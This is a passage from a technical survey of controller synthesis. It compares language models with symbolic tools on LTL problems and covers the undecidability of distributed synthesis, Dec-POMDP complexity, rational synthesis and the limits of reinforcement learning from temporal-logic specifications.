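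The loop returned only one rule, while the game solver found every winning level and every safe action. The engineer also had to supply the loop with a set of levels that a controller can keep the tank in. If the users can draw two units, all four candidates fail, which shows only that no rule in the grammar works for the set {1, 2, 3}. The game solver proved that no controller works at all in this case.

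A synthesiser can guarantee only what its checker verifies. No algorithm can decide whether an arbitrary recursive function is correct, so Cataclyst accepts a program when a search for counterexamples finds none. Researchers later proved by hand that all the programs it produced for the test problems were correct.

### Language models in place of the algorithm

A language model can also propose the candidates. Egolf and colleagues compared GPT-5 with a specialised symbolic tool on four kinds of problem. They prompted GPT-5 once per problem, at medium reasoning effort and with a limit of 16,384 output tokens, and passed its answer to a checker. They gave it no counterexamples because they wanted to know what a language model can do without guidance from a symbolic tool.

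| Task | Problems | Symbolic tool | GPT-5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Controllers from LTL | 433 | ltlsynt: 396 | 229 |
| Syntax-guided synthesis | 148 | cvc5: 137 | 143 |
| Distributed protocols | 171 | PolySemist: 140 | 136 |
| Recursive functions | 42 | Cataclyst: 41 | 41 |

GPT-5 was far behind only on LTL. All 433 LTL problems were realizable, and ltlsynt took 4.6 seconds on average for those it solved, against 107 seconds for GPT-5. GPT-5 ran out of tokens on 72 problems, made syntax errors on 51 and violated the formula on 40. On another 41, the checker ran out of time before it could verify GPT-5's answer. The checker also ran out of time on 42 of ltlsynt's 396 solutions, but those count as solved because ltlsynt's method guarantees that they are correct. Even if all 41 of GPT-5's unchecked answers were right, it would have solved only 270 problems, compared with ltlsynt's 396.

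For the protocol problems, both tools received a protocol with gaps in one or two actions, and a grammar for filling them. The number of computers was fixed, so a model checker could examine every case. PolySemist solved 16 problems that neither GPT-5 nor a smaller model, Qwen, solved, and the two language models solved 17 that PolySemist did not. GPT-5 solved 136 problems with the grammar and 149 without it, though the task is easier without the grammar.

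Two months later, Schmitt, Cosler and colleagues reached the opposite conclusion about LTL in *Natural Synthesis* (2026). They gave all 1,586 problems of the 2025 competition to newer language models at their highest reasoning settings. The models wrote controllers in Verilog, a standard hardware design language. If the model checker found a violation, the language model received the counterexample and could repair its design up to twice.

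| Method | First attempt | After one counterexample | After two |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 1,392 | 1,449 | 1,467 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 1,193 | 1,311 | 1,355 |
| ltlsynt | 1,297 | – | – |
| SemML, 2025 version | 1,295 | – | – |

Schmitt and colleagues attribute the different conclusion to four design choices: feedback, output language, reasoning budget and the inclusion of unrealizable problems. Feedback added 75 solutions for GPT-5.5 and 162 for Gemini, but GPT-5.5 had already beaten ltlsynt on its first attempt.

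Reasoning made a much larger difference. GPT-5.5 solved 123 problems without reasoning, 911 at low effort and 1,287 at medium effort. It solved only 14 more at the highest effort than at high effort.

The output language mattered in the earlier experiment too. GPT-5's 229 solutions were in SMV, the input language of the model checker. When Egolf and colleagues asked for AIGER, a bare list of memory cells and gates, GPT-5 solved 150 problems and made 145 syntax errors. Verilog is more compact than either for some tasks. One competition problem requires a detector that signals when each of 27 clients has reported since the last signal. An explicit state machine needs a state for every set of clients that may have reported, or about 134 million states. The Verilog program stores this information in one 27-bit register and updates it in one line.

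For an unrealizable problem, the language model has to write a program for the environment that defeats every controller, and the model checker verifies that program rather than a controller. GPT-5.5's first attempts solved 752 unrealizable problems and 640 realizable ones. Egolf and colleagues had left out unrealizable problems, so *Natural Synthesis* is misleading where it lists GPT-5's result as 229 out of 1,586. GPT-5 attempted only 433 problems, so its success rate was 53%, not 14%.

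Neither experiment separates these choices from the change of model. At medium effort, GPT-5.5 used about 3,450 reasoning tokens per problem. GPT-5, also set to medium, used about 8,930 tokens per problem and solved a much smaller share. A better model therefore probably explains part of the difference. The problems are also public, so the models may have seen some of them in training. Schmitt and colleagues removed names and comments from the specifications, but this doesn't rule that out.

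The symbolic tools have also improved. SemML 2.0 synthesised 1,391 Mealy machines, which is close to GPT-5.5's total on first attempts and 76 below its total with feedback. The conditions differed, since SemML 2.0 had 30 minutes per problem on one server and the competition allows an hour. The SYNT (2026) workshop programme listed the next competition's results for 25 July. These experiments used a version of GPT-5.5 from April 2026, so newer models may well do better.

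When a language model proposes the controller, the guarantee comes entirely from the model checker. A controller that passes the check is as trustworthy as one from ltlsynt. But if the language model finds no controller, the user still doesn't know whether one exists, while the classical algorithm would eventually determine this. The check has also become the bottleneck. According to *Natural Synthesis*, a significant share of the unsolved problems remained open because the model checker ran out of time, so some of the designs it was checking may be correct.

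### One design for any number of clients, and designs from English

A classical tool has to start again if the detector must serve 28 clients instead of 27. The goal of parameterised synthesis is a single design that works for any number of clients. No algorithm can solve this problem in general, but a language model can still propose a design. Schmitt and colleagues collected 57 such specifications from the competition problems. Over three runs each, GPT-5.5 solved an average of 35.7 and Gemini 35.0. With counterexamples, Gemini's average was 38.3, while GPT-5.5 did not improve.

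"Solved" is a weaker claim here than before. The model checker checked each design for individual values of n, up to the largest in the competition. This is thorough testing rather than a proof, because a design that passes could still fail for a larger n.

With n fixed at its largest value, the symbolic tools SemML and ltlsynt each solved 19 of the same 57 specifications, while GPT-5.5 solved 41.0 and Gemini 38.3. Schmitt and colleagues then described each specification in English and had Gemini work from the description. On average, 31.7 designs satisfied the correct formal specification when Gemini wrote the Verilog directly, and 30.0 did when it first translated the English into a formal specification.

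The translations were much less reliable than these totals suggest. On average, 9.3 of the 57 were provably equivalent to the correct specification and 8.7 were provably different. Another 12.7 still had syntax errors after three attempts, and the comparison ran out of time for the rest. The format, a richer language built on LTL, may have made the task harder.

A wrong translation can also keep a user from noticing that a design is wrong. Of the designs that Gemini produced through a translation, 33.7 satisfied the translated specification, but only 25.7 also satisfied the correct one. A user who had only the translation would have accepted the other eight. Some of those may still match the English descriptions, because several descriptions were ambiguous, but the proof would not establish that they do.

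### The conditions behind the guarantee

Classical synthesis rests on five conditions, and the tank meets all of them. Learning puts each of them at risk.

| Condition | At the tank | What happens with learning agents |
|---|---|---|
| The model is known | The engineer can list every possible next level | An agent that learns by trial has seen only some of the transitions |
| One decision-maker | One algorithm chooses the whole pump rule | Each agent chooses its own policy for its own reward |
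| Shared information | The controller reads the exact level on which the requirement depends | Agents see different things through sensors and networks that make errors |
| Fixed behaviour after design | The pump rule stays as it was when the proof was made | Each round of training can change the policy |
| An artefact small enough to check | Six cases cover the rule | A neural network may have thousands of parameters or many more |

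A controller can depend on its model in ways that nobody notices at design time. *Universal Safety Controllers with Learned Prophecies* (Finkbeiner, Metzger and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a scheduler that must never assign a task to a busy processor. If each of two processors is busy for exactly one step after receiving a task, a synthesised controller can alternate between them. On a machine where tasks take longer, the same controller overloads a processor.

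Their alternative is a controller that attaches a condition to each possible output, such as "processor 1 is not busy". An algorithm learns these conditions from example systems. When the controller meets a new system, a checker tests which conditions hold and therefore which outputs are safe. This lets the controller adapt to a system that nobody knew at design time. It still needs a model of that system before it can act with a guarantee, so the approach only postpones the first condition.

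Incomplete information can turn a winning position into a losing one. With an exact gauge, the controller can win from levels 1, 2 and 3. Suppose instead that the gauge shows only whether the level is 2. If the tank starts at level 2, the controller can still win by remembering its last action. For example, if it pumped at level 2 and the gauge now reads "not 2", the level must be 3. But if the tank may start at any level, no action is safe after a first reading of "not 2", because level 1 requires the pump to be on and level 3 requires it to be off.

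Learning agents differ in which conditions they break. A trained and frozen network, working alone in a known environment with accurate sensors, may break only the last one. An agent that explores an unknown environment also lacks the model, and if it keeps learning after installation, its behaviour is no longer fixed. Several agents that learn from different observations break all five. Even without learning, synthesis is undecidable in general for as few as two controllers that see different things.

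## Synthesising several controllers that see different things

Suppose one engineer designs the controllers for both robots at the crossing. The robots now share a specification, so neither has to guard against the other, but each still has its own sensors. At every step, customers may ask either robot or both to cross. Robot 1 sees only its own request, ask₁, and robot 2 sees only ask₂. The robots must never enter together, and if exactly one of them has a request, that robot must enter immediately.

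A single controller that reads both requests can realize this specification. If one robot has a request, the controller sends that robot, and if both do, it picks one. The specification is unrealizable for two separate controllers that each see only their own robot's request. Robot 1 must enter whenever it has a request, because robot 2 may have none. Robot 2 must follow the same rule, so the robots collide whenever both have a request.

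The game solver for a single controller would miss this because it chooses the joint action using both requests. The general problem is called distributed synthesis. For each controller i, an algorithm has to find a function fᵢ that maps the sequence of inputs controller i has read so far to its next output, so that every combined run satisfies the formula. An architecture specifies which signals each controller, or process, reads and writes.

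A single controller with a poor sensor can keep track of every state the system might be in, as the tank controller did when its gauge showed only "2" or "not 2". This is not enough with two controllers, because robot 1's best action depends on what robot 2 will do. That in turn depends on what robot 2 has seen and which actions by robot 1 it must allow for, and so on.

### Why no algorithm can solve every case

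Amir Pnueli and Roni Rosner proved in 1990 that distributed synthesis from LTL is undecidable for two processes with separate inputs and no communication. This means no algorithm can always determine whether suitable controllers exist. The proof turns any Turing machine M, a simple mathematical model of a computer, into a formula that two processes can satisfy exactly when M halts. An algorithm for distributed synthesis would therefore solve the halting problem, which Alan Turing had proved impossible in 1936.

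*Parameterized Synthesis* (Jacobs and Bloem, 2014) restates the construction. A configuration of M consists of its tape contents, head position and internal state. Each process can print configurations one symbol at a time. The environment sends each process its own start signals, and neither process can observe the other's signals or output. The environment sends start signals only while both processes are printing blanks, and the numbers of signals it has sent to the two never differ by more than one.

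A process must print a configuration after each start signal, and the first configuration it prints must be M's initial configuration. The other rules apply when both processes receive a start signal at the same time.

| Signal number for process 2 | What the formula requires |
|---|---|
| Second | Process 1 prints the successor of what process 2 prints |
| Third | Both print the same configuration |
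| Fourth | Process 2 prints the successor of what process 1 prints |

Process 1 can't tell these cases apart, so its third configuration has to be right in all of them. Write cₖ for the k-th configuration that process 1 prints and dₖ for the k-th that process 2 prints. The rules require cₖ = dₖ and require cₖ₊₁ to be the successor of dₖ, so cₖ₊₁ is the successor of cₖ. Both processes must therefore print the true run of M from the beginning, although no rule compares a process's output with its own earlier output.

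The last requirement is that each process eventually print the halting state, as long as the start signals keep coming. If M halts, two finite controllers can satisfy the formula by printing its whole run, but if M never halts, no controllers can satisfy it. A single controller that saw both signals could satisfy the formula without printing M's real run. For example, when the two counts are equal, it could print the same halting configuration on both outputs whether or not M ever reaches it.

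### Information forks

Bernd Finkbeiner and Sven Schewe showed in 2005 that distributed synthesis is decidable exactly for architectures without an information fork. In *Symmetric Synthesis* (2017), Ehlers and Finkbeiner describe a fork as a pair of processes that each have access to some outside input the other cannot read. In *Distributed Synthesis for Parameterized Temporal Logics* (2017), Jacobs, Tentrup and Zimmermann give a small example of an architecture with a fork and one without.

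| Architecture | Path of the signals | Fork | Synthesis |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separate inputs | environment → a → process 1 → c, and environment → b → process 2 → d | yes | undecidable |
| Pipeline | environment → a → process 1 → b → process 2 → c | no | decidable |

In the pipeline, process 2 reads only the signal b, which process 1 wrote, so process 1 has all the information that process 2 has. Because the processes can be ranked by their information in this way, an algorithm can eliminate them one by one until an ordinary problem with a single controller remains, although the running time can grow by another exponential with each process.

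The robots at the crossing form a pipeline if robot 1 has the only camera and robot 2 acts only on robot 1's radio signals. If robot 2 gets its own camera and cannot share what it sees, the architecture has a fork. The second camera may help at the crossing, but it makes the general design problem undecidable.

The criterion is about architectures, and many specifications are still easy to decide for an architecture with a fork. Jacobs and colleagues note that more architectures become decidable if every requirement relates only the inputs and outputs of a single process. Requirements such as "never enter together" do not meet this condition because they involve more than one process.

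Requiring every robot to run the same software is a further restriction. Two identical robots with identical inputs always make the same choice, so they either both wait or both enter. Ehlers and Finkbeiner avoid this by giving every process all the inputs in a rotated order, so that each can distinguish "my request" from "the other robot's request". Synthesis is then decidable, in time exponential in the number of processes. If the identical processes see only some of the inputs, synthesis becomes undecidable, even in cases where it would be decidable if the processes could differ.

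### Communication over unreliable links

If every message arrived, the robots could share everything they saw and act as one controller, but radio links lose messages. Bollig, Ghosh and colleagues (2026), in *Distributed LTL Synthesis under Arbitrary Message Adversaries*, studied two processes that send each other their complete histories in every round, over a link that always delivers at least one of the two messages. They proved that synthesis from LTL is still undecidable, and they checked their main theorems in the proof assistant Lean.

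The difficulty arises because a sender gets no confirmation of whether its message arrived. Bollig and colleagues contrast their theorem with an earlier one from 2022 about links with acknowledgements, which immediately report to both processes which messages arrived. With acknowledgements, synthesis is decidable exactly when the number of consecutive rounds without any delivery has a fixed limit. A link that delivers at least one message per round satisfies this condition.

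The proof uses the uncertainty about delivery as memory. After one round, there are three possible histories: only robot 1's message arrived, both messages arrived, or only robot 2's message arrived. Robot 2 can't distinguish the first two, because it has heard from robot 1 in both, and robot 1 likewise can't distinguish the last two. The histories thus form the links of a chain, in which neighbouring links share what one robot has seen. Each further round splits every link into three, so after r rounds the chain has 3ʳ links.

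An LTL formula is true or false of a single run, so it can relate the two robots' outputs only within a single history. But a robot must give the same output in any two histories that look the same to it. If the formula requires both robots always to output the same letter, that letter must be the same in every history in the chain. Rules about single runs can therefore control a pattern across all possible histories.

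Bollig and colleagues store a number c in this pattern. The robots' outputs label each link 0 or 1, and c is the number for which a fraction 3⁻ᶜ of the links have the label 1. Here is a counter that goes up by one, stays the same and goes down by one:

| Round | Operation | Links | Links labelled 1 | Fraction | Counter |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | start | 3 | 3 | 1 | 0 |
| 2 | add one | 9 | 3 | 1/3 | 1 |
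| 3 | no change | 27 | 9 | 1/3 | 1 |
| 4 | subtract one | 81 | 81 | 1 | 0 |

The number of links triples every round. The robots add one to the counter by keeping the number of 1s the same, leave the counter unchanged by tripling the number of 1s, and subtract one by multiplying the number of 1s by nine. A link has only three successors, so it can't produce nine 1s by itself. The robots therefore also output a carry between 0 and 8, which balances surpluses and shortfalls between neighbouring links, much as in addition by hand.

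Two such counters and a finite list of instructions can simulate any computer program. The formula is realizable exactly when the simulated program never halts. Unlike Pnueli and Rosner's construction, this one needs no inputs, because the link supplies all the uncertainty. The formula is a safety property, so realizability is undecidable here even for safety requirements.

### When the link is good enough

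Bollig and colleagues also showed that, if a finite automaton can describe the sequences of deliveries a link permits, synthesis is decidable exactly when consensus is repeatedly solvable in bounded time. In consensus, a standard problem in distributed computing, each process starts with a proposal, and both must make the same final choice from those proposals. Consensus is repeatedly solvable in bounded time if, after any history the link permits, the processes can start a new consensus task and are certain to finish it within a fixed number of rounds.

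Applied to three links, the theorem gives the following answers.

| What the link delivers | Consensus | Synthesis |
|---|---|---|
| Exactly one message in every round | always possible within one round | decidable |
| One or both messages in every round | impossible | undecidable |
| One or both messages in every round, and both in every round from some point on | possible, but with no fixed deadline | undecidable |

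On the first link, a robot that receives a message knows that its own was lost, and a robot that receives nothing knows that its own arrived. Both can therefore choose the proposal that got through. On the second link, a robot that receives a message can't tell whether its own arrived, so synthesis is harder even though this link sometimes delivers more messages. The third link eventually becomes perfect, but at an unknown time, so the robots may remain uncertain for arbitrarily long.

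The same chain of histories explains the criterion. If the communication link never delivers both messages, the chain loses the middle one of every three connections and breaks into pieces. More generally, whenever the processes can always reach consensus by a fixed deadline, the pieces have bounded length, so they can't store an unbounded counter. In that case, Bollig and colleagues' algorithm determines whether controllers exist and constructs them if they do. They also state the criterion geometrically. If each infinite history corresponds to a point between 0 and 1, with every round dividing an interval into thirds, the permitted points must be nowhere dense, which means that every interval contains a smaller interval with no permitted points.

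The result covers only two processes. For an engineer, it means that a guarantee of eventual delivery is a much weaker basis for synthesis than a deadline for agreement.

### Searching for small controllers

Undecidability means that no algorithm gives the right answer for every specification, but an algorithm can still solve many individual cases. A model checker can check proposed finite controllers against the formula even when the architecture has a fork. The language models that completed distributed protocols in the previous section's experiments relied on such checks.

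Finkbeiner and Schewe's bounded synthesis uses this fact systematically. When there are several controllers, it limits the number of states in each one and raises that limit step by step.

Suppose the engineer relaxes the first example so that each request only has to lead to an entry at the same step or the next. The robots must still never enter together. A controller with one state always gives the same output, so either both robots always enter together or at least one never enters. With two states per controller, robot 1 can enter at odd steps and robot 2 at even steps, and neither needs to know about the other's requests.

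A controller with two states, one input bit and an output that depends only on the state can take 64 forms, which gives 4,096 pairs. With three states there are about 34 million pairs. The algorithm therefore writes the problem as a system of constraints instead of trying the pairs one by one. Some of the unknowns are the entries in the controllers' tables, and each table may depend only on that controller's own inputs. The others are whole numbers that count visits to the bad states of an automaton for the formula. Because these numbers have an upper limit, a solution proves that no run visits bad states infinitely often. A constraint solver then either finds a solution or shows that there is none of this size.

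The search eventually finds finite controllers if they exist, but otherwise runs forever unless the engineer has some other way to limit the size a solution could need. Jacobs and colleagues call this a semi-decision procedure. A user who stops the search after a week without finding a solution knows only that no controllers exist up to the size the search has covered.

For some systems, a design that is correct for a few processes is correct for any number. Jacobs and Bloem consider token rings, in which identical processes communicate only by passing a token around. One of their examples is an arbiter that must answer every request and never grant two at once. Its requirements concern at most two processes at a time and do not use the "next" operator. If a design keeps passing the token and satisfies such requirements in rings of up to four processes, it satisfies them in rings of every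 size. Finding the design is still undecidable in general, but Jacobs and Bloem used bounded synthesis to find a simple arbiter.

### The same problem with probabilities

Researchers in planning and machine learning usually model agents with separate views as a decentralised partially observable Markov decision process, or Dec-POMDP. This is a Markov game in which each agent receives only its own observations and all agents share one reward. The aim is to find the combination of policies that gives the highest expected total reward.

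With a fixed number of steps, the problem is decidable because there are only finitely many policies, but their number grows extremely fast as steps are added. Suppose each of two agents has two actions and receives one of two observations after every step. Over four steps, an agent must choose an action for each of 1 + 2 + 4 + 8 = 15 possible histories of observations, which gives 2¹⁵ = 32,768 policies per agent and about a billion pairs of policies. A fifth step raises the number of pairs to about 4.6 × 10¹⁸.

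Daniel Bernstein, Shlomo Zilberstein and Neil Immerman proved in 2000 that no method avoids this growth in general. The table compares how hard it is to decide whether some policy reaches a given expected reward when there are no more steps than states.

| Agents and what they see | Complexity |
|---|---|
| One agent that sees the state (MDP) | solvable in polynomial time |
| One agent with partial observations (POMDP) | PSPACE-complete: needs only polynomial memory, but probably exponential time |
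| Two or more agents with separate observations (Dec-POMDP) | NEXP-complete: provably not solvable in polynomial time |

Approximate answers don't remove the difficulty, because even finding policies guaranteed to come within a small margin of the best remains NEXP-hard.

The exact problem is undecidable without a limit on the number of steps, even for a single agent with partial observations. A discount factor makes approximation possible, since an algorithm can ignore steps so far in the future that they barely affect the total. This does not work for liveness requirements such as G F enter₁, because they depend entirely on what happens in the long run.

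### One planner that sees everything

Engineers often avoid these problems by giving one planner all the information. The synthesis problem then has a single controller again, so it is decidable, but the number of joint states grows exponentially with the number of agents.

Wang, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Correct-by-Design Control Synthesis of Stochastic Multi-agent Systems*, reduce the memory this takes for agents whose movements do not affect one another. Suppose two robots each have to stay in a safe area. If they move independently, the probability that both succeed is

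V(x₁, x₂) = v₁(x₁) · v₂(x₂),

where x₁ and x₂ are their starting states. With 100 states per robot, a full table of V has 10,000 entries, but the two factors have only 200. A more complicated specification may allow several sequences of events that lead to success. V is then a sum of such products, with one term for each sequence. Mathematicians call a table with this structure a low-rank tensor.

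Wang and colleagues calculate that ordinary dynamic programming would need 2.4 × 10⁴¹ bytes for 20 agents with 100 states each. Their method needs 16,000 bytes per term, and their experiments used at most 476 terms, or less than eight megabytes. They ran all the experiments on a laptop.

The robots in these experiments have continuous positions, but the algorithm works on a grid, so Wang and colleagues subtract an allowance for the difference. The result is a proved lower bound on the probability of success in the continuous system. For four robots delivering packages in a plane within 20 steps, the bounds were 0.616, 0.615 and 0.162 from three sets of starting positions.

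The method can compute a bound for 20 agents, but that bound is necessarily weak. With the coarse grid in that experiment, each agent has an error allowance of 0.0717 per step. According to the paper's formula, the allowances combine to

δ = 1 − (1 − 0.0717)²⁰ ≈ 0.77.

The method therefore can't prove a probability above about 0.23 that all 20 agents stay in the safe area, even over a single step and however well the agents perform. A finer grid would reduce the allowance. The experiment shows that the memory problem can be solved for 20 independent agents, but it doesn't show that the method can give such a group a strong guarantee.

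*Compressing Correct-by-Design Synthesis for Stochastic Homogeneous Multi-Agent Systems with Counting LTL* (Qiu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) extends the approach to identical agents and requirements that count them, such as "at least half of the robots eventually reach the depot". Counting creates many cases because, with six robots, 63 combinations satisfy "at least one robot is at the depot". Since the robots are identical, many of the factors in the products are the same, and the new method stores each distinct factor only once. The older method ran out of memory beyond eight agents, while the new one handled 3 to 18 agents on two simple specifications, with time and memory growing roughly in proportion to the number of agents.

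Qiu and colleagues again list probabilities for four agents. The bounds from three starting positions were 1.0, 0.6051 and 0.3382. The first position apparently satisfies the requirement from the outset, because one robot starts in the target region. Their theorem covers the finite grid model, so a guarantee for continuous robots would also have to account for the grid approximation.

Both methods use a heuristic to find policies. The bound is valid for the policy they return, but a better one may exist. Each agent's action depends on its own state and on the current state of the specification's automaton, which records the group's progress. The agents have to share this record while they operate, so unreliable links remain a problem. The methods also don't apply to robots that push, block or swerve around one another, because those robots' movements are not independent.

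### Agents with their own goals

So far, we have assumed that one engineer designs all the controllers for a common purpose. If the robots at the crossing belong to different companies, no single engineer can choose both controllers. Treating the other robot as an adversary is too cautious, because its goal is to get across and it gains nothing from a collision.

Dana Fisman, Orna Kupferman and Yoad Lustig introduced rational synthesis for this situation in 2010. The input is a specification φ₀ for the system and a separate goal φᵢ for each agent in its environment. The output is a controller for the system and a suggested strategy for every agent. Together, these must satisfy φ₀ and form an equilibrium. In a Nash equilibrium, the best-known kind, an agent whose goal is not met cannot achieve it by changing only its own strategy.

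Suppose each robot wants to enter alone infinitely often:

φ₁ = G F (enter₁ ∧ ¬enter₂) and φ₂ = G F (enter₂ ∧ ¬enter₁).

If robot 1 enters at odd steps and robot 2 at even steps, both achieve their goals and neither gains anything by deviating. This gives some support to the earlier assumption that robot 2 stays out at odd steps.

But the same goals permit an equilibrium in which both robots enter at every step. They collide every time, and neither achieves its goal. Neither robot can enter alone by changing only its own strategy, because the other is always there. An equilibrium therefore guarantees safety only if the specification also requires safety and the agents follow the suggested strategies rather than those of another equilibrium.

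Kupferman, Giuseppe Perelli and Moshe Vardi later proposed a stronger version for agents that ignore suggestions. The algorithm chooses only the system's controller, and φ₀ must hold in every equilibrium possible with that controller. For example, the system could be a pair of barriers that open one side of the crossing at odd steps and the other at even steps. The robots can't collide, whichever equilibrium they reach.

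For the usual kinds of equilibrium, Fisman and colleagues' version is no harder than ordinary LTL synthesis when every agent sees everything. The earlier difficulty returns when agents see different things. Emmanuel Filiot, Raffaella Gentilini and Jean-François Raskin proved in 2018 that with three or more such players, it is undecidable whether a Nash equilibrium exists.

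## Learning a policy from a specification when the model is unknown

Every algorithm so far has needed a model of the environment. A warehouse robot may have to start without one. It knows its position and its possible actions, but not how likely each action is to work. In reinforcement learning, the robot finds this out by trial. The environment is still an MDP, but its transition probabilities are unknown. The goal is a policy that maximises the probability of satisfying a formula φ. The robot can observe which propositions hold in each state and can usually return to the start and try again.

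### From a formula to a reward

The standard procedure translates the formula into an automaton, runs the automaton alongside the MDP, gives a reward whenever the automaton is in an accepting state, and trains a policy on that reward with an ordinary learning algorithm.

Suppose the robot must reach a parcel and then return to its depot:

F (parcel ∧ F depot).

In the corridor between the parcel and the depot, the right direction depends on whether the robot has already been to the parcel, so its position alone isn't enough to choose a direction. The automaton's state records the missing information. It stays in q₀ until the robot reaches the parcel, then in q₁ until the robot reaches the depot, and then in q₂ forever. A Büchi automaton accepts a run that visits accepting states infinitely often, so q₂ is the accepting state.

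With 100 positions and three automaton states, the robot learns an action for each of the 300 pairs of a position and an automaton state. These pairs are the states of the product MDP, which a program does not have to construct in advance. Perez, Somenzi and Trivedi (2023), in *A PAC Learning Algorithm for LTL and Omega-Regular Objectives in MDPs*, note that the program can instead update the automaton after each step the robot takes, which also works when the transition probabilities are unknown.

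Automata that guess are less of a problem here than in a game, because an adversary can exploit a guess but chance does not react to it. For F G ¬person, the agent can guess that the last person has left once it has reached a part of the environment where nobody will appear again. *Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning with Temporal Logic Specifications* (Hammond, Abate and colleagues, 2021) uses limit-deterministic Büchi automata, which guess only when they jump from an initial part to an accepting part. Each jump becomes an extra action, and the agent learns when to take it.

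### When the reward favours the wrong policy

Ordinary reinforcement learning discounts later rewards. Palasamudram, Svoboda and colleagues (2026) point out in *Reinforcement Learning for Reachability* that, for a goal such as F depot, a run that first reaches the goal at step k then earns γᵏ instead of 1. The learner therefore trades the probability of success against speed, although speed is not part of the formula.

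Suppose the robot can reach the depot by two routes. The short one takes 2 steps, but with probability 0.1 the robot has an accident and never arrives. The detour takes 20 steps and always succeeds. The formula favours the detour, by 1 to 0.9. The discounted reward may not:

| γ | Short route | Detour | Learner prefers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.99 | 0.9 × 0.99² ≈ 0.882 | 0.99²⁰ ≈ 0.818 | the short route |
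| 0.999 | 0.9 × 0.999² ≈ 0.898 | 0.999²⁰ ≈ 0.980 | the detour |

Any γ above about 0.9942 gives the right answer here. If the detour were 1,000 steps longer than the short route, γ would have to exceed 0.99989. No fixed value is high enough for every environment, and the designer doesn't know which environment the robot is in. Rajeev Alur and colleagues proved more generally in 2022 that no translation of such goals into discounted rewards always preserves optimal policies, or even near-optimal ones.

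Hammond and colleagues avoid the bias towards short routes by discounting only when the automaton is in an accepting state. A run that visits accepting states infinitely often then earns 1 + γ + γ² + … = 1/(1 − γ), however long the robot takes between visits. With γ = 0.9, the short route is worth 9 and the detour 10.

A run with only f accepting visits still earns (1 − γᶠ)/(1 − γ), which can also mislead the learner. Suppose robot 1 has to enter the crossing infinitely often. One policy finds a charger with probability 0.5 and then keeps entering for ever, and otherwise never enters. Another enters exactly ten times before its battery runs out. With γ = 0.9, the first policy is worth 5 and the second about 6.5, so the learner chooses a policy that never satisfies the formula. With γ = 0.99, the values are 50 and about 9.6, so the learner chooses the first. Hammond and colleagues prove that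 a suitable γ below 1 exists, but it depends on probabilities the agents have yet to learn.

Steps without a discount also make the values harder to estimate. A learner normally estimates a state's value from its estimate of the next state's value. In a loop without rewards or discounts, wrong estimates can persist because each is updated to match the next. Hammond and colleagues therefore delay each update until the run reaches a reward or a state whose estimated value is zero.

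Even a correct reward can be hard to learn from if it comes only at the end of a long task, because the agent almost never earns it in early trials. Many methods therefore add rewards for intermediate progress. Bansal's *Specification-Guided Reinforcement Learning* shows how this can go wrong in a building with nine rooms, where the agent has to reach region S₁ or S₂ and then S₃ without touching an obstacle. The algorithms learn to go to S₂, which is easier to reach because no obstacle is in the way. But there is no direct path from S₂ to S₃. Compositional methods learn a separate policy for each leg of the task, then use the structure of the specification to plan which legs to combine.

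### What no learning algorithm can promise

A learner that sees only samples can't be certain of finding the best policy, so the usual standard is "probably approximately correct", or PAC. The user chooses an error ε and a failure probability δ. With probability at least 1 − δ, the algorithm must return a policy whose probability of success is within ε of the best possible. The number of samples may grow only polynomially with 1/ε, 1/δ and the numbers of states and actions, and must not depend on the transition probabilities, because the learner doesn't know them.

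*On the (In)Tractability of Reinforcement Learning for LTL Objectives* (Yang, Littman and Carbin, 2021) proved that an LTL formula is PAC-learnable in this sense exactly when it is finitary. A formula is finitary if, for some fixed H, the first H steps of any run determine whether the run satisfies it. For example, "Robot 1 enters within ten steps" is finitary, but F enter₁, G ¬(enter₁ ∧ enter₂) and G F enter₁ are not.

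In the central example, a robot faces a gate with two unmarked buttons. One opens the gate and the other locks it permanently, but each press works only with probability p and otherwise does nothing. The specification is F open. The gate opens with probability 1 if the robot keeps pressing the right button, and never opens if it keeps pressing the wrong one.

Until a press has worked, the robot has no information about which button is which. It would return the same policy if the buttons were swapped, and the probabilities of success in the two cases add up to 1. The policy therefore succeeds with probability at most 0.5 in at least one case.

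The chance that nothing has happened after N presses is (1 − p)ᴺ. To see the event at least once with 95% confidence, the robot needs

N ≥ ln 0.05 / ln(1 − p) ≈ 3/p.

This is about 3,000 presses if p = 0.001 and 3 million if p = 0.000001. Since the robot doesn't know a lower limit on p, no number of presses fixed in advance is enough. For any budget of N presses, p could be 1/(100N), and the robot would then have a 99% chance of seeing nothing in all N presses.

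Yang and colleagues prove a lower bound of log(2δ)/log(1 − p) samples, or about 2.3/p for δ = 5%. This is slightly below 3/p because a robot that has seen nothing can still guess and be right half the time. The bound applies even to a learner with a simulator that it can start in any state. To extend the result to every non-finitary formula, they relabel the states of a larger version of the example so that satisfying the formula amounts to finding the right button.

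Safety properties cause the same difficulty. If an action causes a crash with probability p at each step, a robot that repeats it forever is safe with probability 1 when p = 0 and with probability 0 for any p > 0. No finite sample can distinguish an impossible crash from one that hasn't happened yet. A synthesis algorithm with a complete model doesn't face this problem, because the model lists the possible transitions.

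The theorem concerns guarantees that must hold in every environment, so a learner can still do well in a particular one. Yang and colleagues tested existing algorithms on the two-action example with values of p from 0.1 down to 0.001. The algorithms learned good policies but needed many more samples as p shrank. A user who doesn't know p cannot tell whether training has gone on long enough.

### Why a deadline helps

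Suppose the gate has to open within 100 presses. If p = 0.000001, even pressing the right button every time opens the gate with a probability of only about 0.0001. Every policy is then within 0.0001 of the best, so it hardly matters that the robot can't tell the buttons apart.

With a deadline of H presses, the event occurs with probability at most Hp. If this is below ε, the learner can ignore the event. Otherwise p is at least ε/H, the lower limit that was missing without a deadline, and about 3H/ε presses are enough to see the event with 95% confidence. For H = 100 and ε = 0.01, that is 30,000 presses, which the engineer can calculate before training starts.

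### The price of a guarantee

A deadline of H steps rules out requirements such as "robot 1 enters infinitely often" and weakens "never collide" to "do not collide in the first H steps". The automaton also has to count the steps, so with 100 positions and a deadline of 1,000 steps, the product has about 100,000 states.

Discounted logics keep operators such as "eventually" but give later events less weight. Small errors in the transition probabilities then cause only small errors in the value, as they do for discounted rewards, which are PAC-learnable. But a discounted "eventually" can again favour the short, accident-prone route over the reliable detour. Perez and colleagues note that such logics differ significantly in meaning from LTL.

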